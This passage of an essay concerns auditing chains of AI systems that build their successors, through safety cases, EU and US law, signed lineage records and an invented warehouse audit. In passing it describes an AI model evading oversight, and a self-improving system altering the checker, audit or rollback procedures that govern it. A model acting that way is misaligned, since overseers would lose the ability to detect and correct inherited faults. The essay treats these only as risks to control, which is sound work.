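- The scenes that test the one-metre rule are out of reach of both systems.
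- D2 has no route from the training computers to a working cart.
- If a test during training shows the rule weakening, the run stops.

Each claim needs its own evidence, such as a log or a drill in which someone tries to alter the scenes. The last claim matters most, because a case written in advance describes a system that doesn't exist yet. If D2 turns out to be far more capable halfway through training than anyone predicted, the engineers would have to revise the case before continuing.

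A weakness of safety cases is that developers write their own, and people who have to argue that something is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. METR's May review provides a small example. Anthropic's document was structured as a supported argument, but METR found the support inadequate. The remedy is a reviewer who has access to the evidence and some reason to object. OpenAI's proposal would have developers make the argument at the right time, but its value depends on who can reject the case and whether a rejection stops training.

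Embedded evaluators could be such readers. They come from outside organisations but work inside the company over a long period, where they can see models before release. In an essay of 12 September that called on the industry to slow down, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting them. ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. McCandlish notes that METR's 11-week assessment was separate and began earlier, but he calls it a good illustration of why evaluators are useful.

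METR's assessment shows that deep access is possible, but not that the new commitment works. METR saw only an 11-week period, whereas an embedded evaluator could watch one model being used to build the next and then check whether the successor got the tests it should have had. Anthropic could withhold information from METR that it considered too sensitive, and did so in a small number of cases. An embedded evaluator would also have limited power if it could be refused documents or barred from publishing findings.

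Anthropic has also promised its own report on the pace of its research and where it stands relative to its policy, which readers will be able to compare with METR's account.

### What the law examines

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems and, separately, the general-purpose models that many of them contain. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must carry out a conformity assessment before putting it on the market and again after any substantial modification. A change does not count as substantial if the provider decided on it in advance and included it in the first assessment, much as with planned changes under the Machinery Regulation and the FDA's change plans for medical software. After the EU amended the Act in July, the National Law Review reported that these duties will not apply until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028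 for others.

General-purpose models come closer to D2. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must run evaluations and adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider must also document how it trained the model and where the data came from, so a regulator could ask about some of what an earlier model contributed. The Act's voluntary code of practice lists automating AI research among the capabilities to consider.

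The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain when a changed model counts as a new one. If the original developer keeps training a model after its large first training run, it legally remains the same model, and the developer's duties continue throughout its life. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, that limit is 3 × 10²⁵. Four successive modifications of 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations each would together use more compute than the original training, but if regulators count each one separately, none would make the company that did it the provider of a new model.

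This measures the effort put into changing a model, not how much its behavior changes. A short course of fine-tuning was enough to make a model favor owls, and a constraint can disappear with just as little training. It's also unclear how far the Act applies to a model that never leaves the company, such as a design system used only to build other systems. The Act exempts research and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, but one of its recitals states that models with systemic risk should always be covered.

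California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses internal use more directly. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk of a model evading oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks. The law requires a company to have and describe a method for handling these risks, but lets the company choose the method.

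Illinois's SB 315 deals with annual audits. Unlike a published framework alone, an audit lets someone from outside compare what the company promised with what it did. But if a developer finishes a model every five or six weeks, nine or ten appear between audits. The auditor would have to use the company's records, if it kept them, to reconstruct how the early ones were built. The same applies to the auditing laws that California adopted in 2026. An audit of whether a company followed its own framework will cover how a successor was built only if the framework promised something about that.

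The White House accord, which is voluntary, is looser still. Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company.

| Measure | What it mainly examines | How far it covers the building of a successor |
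|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The product | A substantial modification requires a new assessment |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The product and the developer | Records of training and data |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Risks from internal use, by the company's own method |
| Annual audits, as in Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | Depends on the records and the scope of the audit |
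| White House accord | The developer | Left to each company's controls |
| OpenAI's proposed safety cases | A training run | Directly, if the case covers the earlier model's part in it |

Only the last of these applies to the process of building a successor. The others could reveal that a successor had lost a constraint, but only after it was built, through tests of the successor or evidence that the company had broken its own procedure.

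### Should every generation need approval?

A rule could close this gap by forbidding a developer to use a new model until someone independent has approved it. The first argument for such a rule is that a delay between audits gives faults time to spread, since a fault in a design system passes to whatever it builds. If a developer builds nine or ten new models in a year and is audited once, a fault that arises just after the audit could reach all of them.

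To do much good, the rule would also have to apply before a company uses a model internally. Anthropic's strongest models were assisting its researchers before public release, so approval at release would come after such a model had helped to build its successor.

Anthropic's August risk report is another argument for an independent decision. KSL reports METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This is a problem even if no one acted in bad faith, because Anthropic was assessing itself while preparing to sell shares, and crossing the threshold would bring obligations.

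However, approval takes time. METR's assessment lasted 11 weeks. The comparison is rough because METR was studying a company's pace, not approving a model, but a team that needed 11 weeks for each approval could complete only four or five a year. A company producing nine or ten models a year would have to wait, or regulators would need two or three such teams for every developer. Some people would welcome the wait. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Trump opposed it. A requirement in one country would also not apply to models trained in another.

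Approvers may also be unable to tell a good model from a bad one. If an approver did no better than the auditing agent in AuditBench with its best tool, 42 per cent of hidden faults would pass at each approval, and the official approval would make people less inclined to look again. This objection is partly valid, but it applies equally to an annual audit with the same tools, which would also let a fault run for longer before the first check.

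It is also hard to define what counts as a new generation. Developers update models continuously, and an agent may revise its own instructions dozens of times in a day. If every edit needs approval, the approver will accept most of them without careful review. If only large training runs need approval, a developer can split its changes into pieces that each fall below the limit, or combine a year's changes into one run too large for anyone to examine properly.

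A narrower requirement would avoid the worst of this. Ordinary product testing is adequate for the cart controller C1, which builds nothing, but not for D2 or for a language model with permission to change the training data, training code or tests for the next model. Regulators could require approval when a system receives that permission. Smaller updates could go ahead without approval until their total effect, measured against the last fully approved version, passes a fixed limit. This would reduce the number of approvals without letting small changes add up unnoticed. However, a developer could still misjudge which permissions matter, and measuring the total effect requires a test for each constraint that people want to keep.

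Companies would also have to let the approver see what Anthropic removed from METR's public report. McCandlish's worry that publishing this material would hand rivals a set of instructions is reasonable, but an approver could inspect it confidentially, as METR did. Acting on the evidence is harder. METR could only publish an opinion that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold, and it had no authority to stop the next training run.

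## What would an audit of the whole chain have to examine?

An auditor who visits once a year may find nine or ten new models, some of which helped to build the others. Tests of the newest model would show only how it behaves now, so the auditor also has to examine the rest of the chain to learn where a fault came from, which other models have it, and whether a fault the company repaired in the spring has come back.

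### Four units of audit

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* divides this work into four units. A *state* is one version of a system, and an *update* is an accepted change from one version to the next. A *trajectory* is a series of versions over time. A *lineage* is the whole network of systems, data and tools that descend from one another.

| Unit | Evidence needed | Failure it can reveal |
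|---|---|---|
| State (C2) | Test results, with the number and kind of encounters | C2 breaks the one-metre rule |
| Update (C1 to C2) | Both versions tested by the same checker under the same conditions | The change made the cart less safe |
| Trajectory (C1, C2, C3, …) | Saved copies of every version, tested against one fixed standard | Small losses add up, or a repaired fault returns |
| Lineage (everything made from C2 or its data) | A record of what each item came from, and tests of the descendants | The fault has spread to other controllers or design systems |

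An audit of a trajectory should separate the rate of failure from the number of failures. If a fleet of ten carts has one near miss a month and later grows to a hundred carts with five a month, near misses have risen fivefold while the rate per cart has halved.

The auditor records how many descendants in a lineage have a fault, how many steps it has travelled and how long it took to show up. The auditor has to list untested descendants separately from those that passed, or the count will look better than it should. The lineage record shows only the routes a fault could have taken. To find out which one it took, engineers have to remove the suspected source, rebuild and test again.

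The auditor also needs to examine the candidates that the checker rejected. Suppose a design system offers two controllers, one that breaks the safety rule in 10 per cent of difficult encounters and one that breaks it in 30 per cent. If the scoring rule always picks the second because it delivers faster, selection has raised the rate of violations ten percentage points above the average of the two. Somebody who saw only the adopted controllers would probably blame the design system.

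### What a signature proves

A *lineage record* lists the systems, data, tools and approvals that went into a successor. Software companies already keep similar records, because attackers sometimes alter a program after it is written but before it reaches users. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders took over the platform that built the company's software and inserted malicious code during each build.

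The in-toto framework is designed to guard against such tampering. A project's owner writes and signs a *layout*, which lists the steps and who may perform them. Whoever performs a step then signs a *link*, a record of the command and the files involved. Each step is tied to particular cryptographic keys, so in-toto rejects a genuine signature from someone who isn't authorized to perform that step.

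SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that sets requirements for the build itself. The build platform records who built the program, by what process and from what inputs. At level 1 of SLSA's *Build* track, this record may be unsigned and is trivial to forge. At level 2, the platform signs it. At level 3, the platform must also keep the signing key away from the build steps and stop one build from influencing another. In the warehouse, D2 must therefore never hold the key that signs D3's record.

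A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key vouched for this exact file and that nobody has changed it since. If D2 writes a controller that fails to notice kneeling workers, the platform will sign an accurate record of D2 writing it. Thompson's corrupted compiler could also have had a perfect record, showing clean source code and an authorised compiler. SLSA explicitly does not cover code quality or producers who deliberately make malicious software. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) likewise warns against treating such records as automatic proof that a system is safe, meets its requirements or has human authorisation.

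An SLSA level also covers only one product, not its components. A successor could therefore have a level 3 record even if nobody knows how its teacher model was trained, and the owl experiments showed how much a teacher's training can matter. The auditor has to ask for a record for every earlier step in the chain.

Some companies now sign AI models as well. NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a paper on compressed models. Compression rounds a model's parameters so that it runs on cheaper hardware. This produces a new file that the original signature does not cover and that may behave slightly differently.

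According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), lists of a program's components also omit which working session introduced a change, which model and tools made it, and whether a person reviewed it. A lineage record for D3 would need all of that, as well as the training data, the rejected candidates, the checker's version and the share of the error budget already spent.

### Which evidence can the next version inherit?

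A safety case for C1 contains many separate claims. Engineers can mark each claim as still valid for C2, to be retested, or void, because retesting them all would take a lot of work and copying them all across would be careless. Suppose C2 runs on a heavier cart with the same brakes, and uses a camera where C1 had a crude sensor that stopped for any obstacle.

| Claim about C1 | What is different in C2 | Status |
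|---|---|---|
| The brakes act within 0.2 seconds of a command | Nothing that affects the delay | Still valid |
| The cart stops within the stated distance | The cart is heavier | Retest |
| Nothing in the controller can override the brakes | D2 rewrote the controller | Retest |
| Tests with upright dummies are enough | The detector recognises people by their legs | Void |

Repeating the old test would not rescue the last claim, because the dummies never kneel. C2 needs a different test.

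Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, set out when an old test result may stand in for a new one. The old result must be an unexpired pass signed by an authorised tester, and the rules of the test, the intended use and everything the test depends on must be unchanged. They built a gate that checks these conditions before a release, and tried nine ways of getting bad evidence past it, such as editing a failed result or reusing a result from another deployment. The gate stopped eight. A gate that checked little more than signatures stopped three, and a gate that allowed a release whenever all the scheduled tests had passed stopped one.

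The ninth, a change to how a fairness test defined its groups, got past every gate because nobody had listed that definition among the test's dependencies. In the warehouse, the simulator's range of postures could easily be missing from the list in the same way.

To see how often this happens, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 changes to 714 public machine-learning projects. These projects used a tool that reruns a step only when something on the step's list changes. In 3.3 per cent of changes, the tool would have reused a result even though code or settings behind it had changed, and this happened at least once in 31 per cent of projects. Of the 40 cases they examined by hand, 36 involved a real omission from the list, and in 14 the change had plausibly altered the result. Evaluation steps were the worst affected, with 4.9 per cent of reused results out of date.

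One of the projects estimates house values for property tax in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024 its maintainers corrected a line in the program that measures how fair the valuations are. That program was not on the list, so the tool would have kept the old fairness figures. In August the maintainers added the missing programs to the list, and the replay found no outdated results in the next 141 changes.

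Much of the problem can be fixed with little extra computation. Automatically listing every piece of code that a step imports cut the share of changes affected from 3.3 to 0.4 per cent, while the share of steps that had to run rose only from 16.6 to 18.4 per cent. Random spot checks helped much less. Rerunning a tenth of the reused steps and fixing each omission found removed at most 22 per cent of the bad cases, because new files kept introducing new omissions.

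### Calculating safety instead of testing it

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes automating the whole safety case. Each claim becomes a machine-readable record of the property, the measurement method, the result, the conditions and the exact file tested. When a component changes, a program finds the claims that depend on it, updates only those, and blocks the release if the new values break the company's policy. Zhao recognises that some claims have to change in kind from one component to the next. Whether a dataset contains personal details is a yes-or-no question, but a model trained on it needs a measurement of how well it resists attempts to extract memorised data.

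The weakness is that some updated values come from formulas instead of tests. In Zhao's example, a chatbot has 8,000 documents that are 95 per cent accurate and receives 2,000 more that are 80 per cent accurate. The program records the weighted average, 92 per cent. That is correct for the documents, but if half of the users' questions are about the new ones, the average accuracy behind the answers is only 87.5 per cent. Documents that contradict each other could make the answers even worse.

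Zhao also suggests, as a cautious rule, giving a combination of two models the lower of their scores, so models scoring 0.8 and 0.6 would get 0.6 together. But if the combination works only when both models work, the true figure could be as low as 0.4, because the models may fail on different cases. A cart, for example, stops for a person only if its detector and brakes both work. Bloomfield and Rushby add that complex systems often fail through unexpected interactions between parts that all meet their requirements, which no formula for combining the parts' scores would predict.

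Zhao demonstrates the method only on the chatbot and presents this as a proof of concept. The method looks useful for finding the claims that a change affects. The calculated values are better treated as a list of what to retest.

### Carlson's chain of proofs

Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, proposes a more ambitious plan for carrying safety across generations. People would build a provably safe first system that is motivated to build a safe successor and prove it safe, and each successor would do the same. Because each system is weaker than the one it has to check, it would rely on interactive proofs, which use repeated questioning, much as engineers can verify a heat-sensing detector they don't understand. A shared ledger, perhaps spread among all earlier generations, would hold a reference copy of the *ethics module*, which contains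 the rules of behaviour. A new system could leave its test environment only if its ethics module matched that copy.

Comparing modules would expose tampering, but it would show only that the module is intact. A system could contain a perfect copy without acting on it.

Carlson also wants to test behaviour by assigning a prime number to each rule or action and multiplying the primes in a sequence. In one example, the question "Is task ethical?" is 31, and the path that leads to it is 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558. Because 558 is divisible by 31, a checker can confirm that the robot asked the question, but not that it reached the right answer. Multiplication also loses the order. "Human approaching?" is 13 and "Wander" is 43, so a robot scores 559 whether it looks for people before or after it moves. Carlson acknowledges this and considers order irrelevant to the test, but it matters for the cart, which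 could hit somebody if it moves before it looks.

Carlson's approach is modeled on a test for prime numbers in which each random trial exposes any non-prime at least three-quarters of the time, so a few dozen trials leave almost no doubt. The larger gap is that no theorem guarantees a similar detection rate for unsafe machines. If D2 leaves out the one-metre rule in one job in a million, a hundred random jobs have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing the omission.

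Carlson acknowledges much of this, calling the result a "weak proof" because the field has no precise definition of safety, and conceding that nobody can yet state ethical axioms precisely. Carlson concludes that the methods are necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" seems too strong, since the small fixed proof checker K works without them. The plan also assumes the inheritance requirement from the start, by giving the first system the motivation to pass safety on.

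### Who may change the checker?

D3 may well find a bug in the simulator or a way to make it faster, and it should be able to propose the change. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* argues that approval must stay with an authority that the proposed change cannot modify or replace. The records and the means of rollback need the same protection. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* warns that a system that revises its own improvement process might also alter the procedures for audit or rollback.

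How independent the auditor must be depends on what is changing. For a routine controller update, another team in the company can run fixed tests. For a new design system, or any change to the checker, the decision should belong to someone the delivery managers cannot overrule or dismiss. The auditor must also not be prone to the same errors as the system being audited, so an outside firm should not examine C2 with a model trained on the same images.

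### What a rollback leaves behind

Returning to an earlier version makes sense when the present one breaks an absolute limit, or when its evidence proves invalid and an older version still has good evidence. The older version's evidence has to hold under present conditions. In Zhao's example, the chatbot's error rate rises from 2 to 5 per cent, probably because users have started asking about topics its documents barely cover, and an automatic rule restores the previous version. But the previous version would face the same questions, so it might do no better.

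Restoring C1 also does not correct the data that C2 produced, the detectors trained on those data or the design systems that learned from C2's success. If they stay in use, the next update can bring the fault back. Physical effects also remain. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* gives the example of an electricity grid, where reverting to an older control program does not reverse a blackout already spreading. Deleting every descendant would be safer but would throw away a lot of sound work, so the survey recommends isolating and retesting those that may be affected. Engineers then have to resume the updates and watch whether the fault returns, because a good score right after a repair may only mean that the current tests no longer trigger it.

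### An audit of three generations of carts

The following audit is invented, including its figures. The limit is one breach in 10,000 encounters, and it applies separately to any group of people that the engineers know to be at risk. The lineage record, somewhat shortened, looks like this:

| Item | Builder | Made from | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | D1 | A sensor that stops the cart for any obstacle | No breach in 69,000 encounters with upright dummies | Approved |
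| D2 | D1 | D1's code | The rule is in all 3,000 of its trial controllers | Approved |
| C2 | D2 | A camera detector trained on image set A, which D1 generated | No breach in 69,000 encounters with upright dummies | Approved |
| D3 | D2 | D2's code, with C2 as a model example | The rule is in all 3,000 of its trial controllers | Approved |
| C3 | D3 | A detector trained on set A and on set B, which C2's detector labelled | No breach in 69,000 encounters with upright dummies | Pending |

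Every entry has a genuine signature. While C3 awaits approval, a worker reports that a cart running C2 kept rolling towards him as he knelt to pick up a box. The engineers write 1,000 test encounters with kneeling people, and the person in charge of the checker, who does not answer to the delivery managers, approves adding them. C3 breaks the rule in 240 of them, so it fails.

The auditor then runs the saved versions through the same encounters. C1 has no breaches and C2 has 230. Comparing C3 only with C2 would have shown a rise of one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The full series shows that the fault first appeared in C2 and has been in service since.

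The record shows how the fault may have reached C3. Set A has no kneeling people, C2's detector learned from it, and the same detector then labelled set B for C3. To test this explanation, the engineers retrain C3's detector in the same way on images from an outside supplier that include people kneeling, and the breaches fall from 240 to 4. This is strong evidence that the images were the cause, but the new version still fails because 4 in 1,000 is 40 times the limit.

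The approvals of D2 and D3 also need another look. Their trial controllers all contained the rule, but nobody had checked whether the detectors in those controllers could recognise a kneeling person. The decision is therefore broader than a refusal of C3:

1. C3 does not go into service, and carts running C2 stop at once.
2. The older, lighter carts go back to C1. The heavier ones stay parked until C1 passes a braking test on them.
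3. Engineers withdraw both image sets, both detectors and the saved copy of C2 that D3 used as an example.
4. D2 and D3 may propose designs but not release them until new trial controllers pass with kneeling people included.
5. Engineers test everything else that D2 built. A forklift controller with its own range sensor passes. Another warehouse bought a copy of C2's detector and has not replied, so the record lists that copy as untested.
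6. After the repair, the engineers test the next two generations for the same fault.

If the managers had replaced C2 with C1 and done nothing else, D3's saved example and set B would have stayed in use, and C4 might well have had the same fault.

### Costs, tools and missing demonstrations

Checking the records takes almost no time. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's gate took about 42 millionths of a second per record. Most of the effort would go into keeping every version in working order and testing the design systems. Retesting D3 alone could take 90 million encounters, and the carts would stand idle in the meantime.

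Old versions may not run. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried to rerun 40 of the outdated steps, chosen from those that looked easiest to reproduce, and could not reproduce 32 of them, often because a file or software package was missing. Four more gave different outputs when run twice on the same version. An auditor working a year later should expect similar trouble, so when a version is approved, someone needs to test that it can be rebuilt.

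No auditor can read 3,000 controllers, so programs and AI models will do much of the reading. Those tools may come from the chain under audit. Even Mukhopadhyay and Nalla wrote their gate and analysis programs with help from OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools, though they reviewed the code themselves. Auditors can limit this dependence by freezing their tools before the audit, planting known faults for them to find, and reading a random sample by hand. For the most important checks, they can add a second tool from an unrelated source, just as diverse double-compiling uses a second compiler to check the first.

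No published audit appears to have followed one safety rule through several generations of a leading AI company's models, traced a fault to its source, repaired the models that inherited it and shown that the fault did not return once development resumed. METR's reviews examined individual models, company arguments and monitoring systems. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla studied ordinary data projects. The four units of audit are still a proposal. Researchers could test it by planting a fault early in a chain of small models, letting the chain run for several generations, and asking auditors who don't know what the fault is to find every system that has it.
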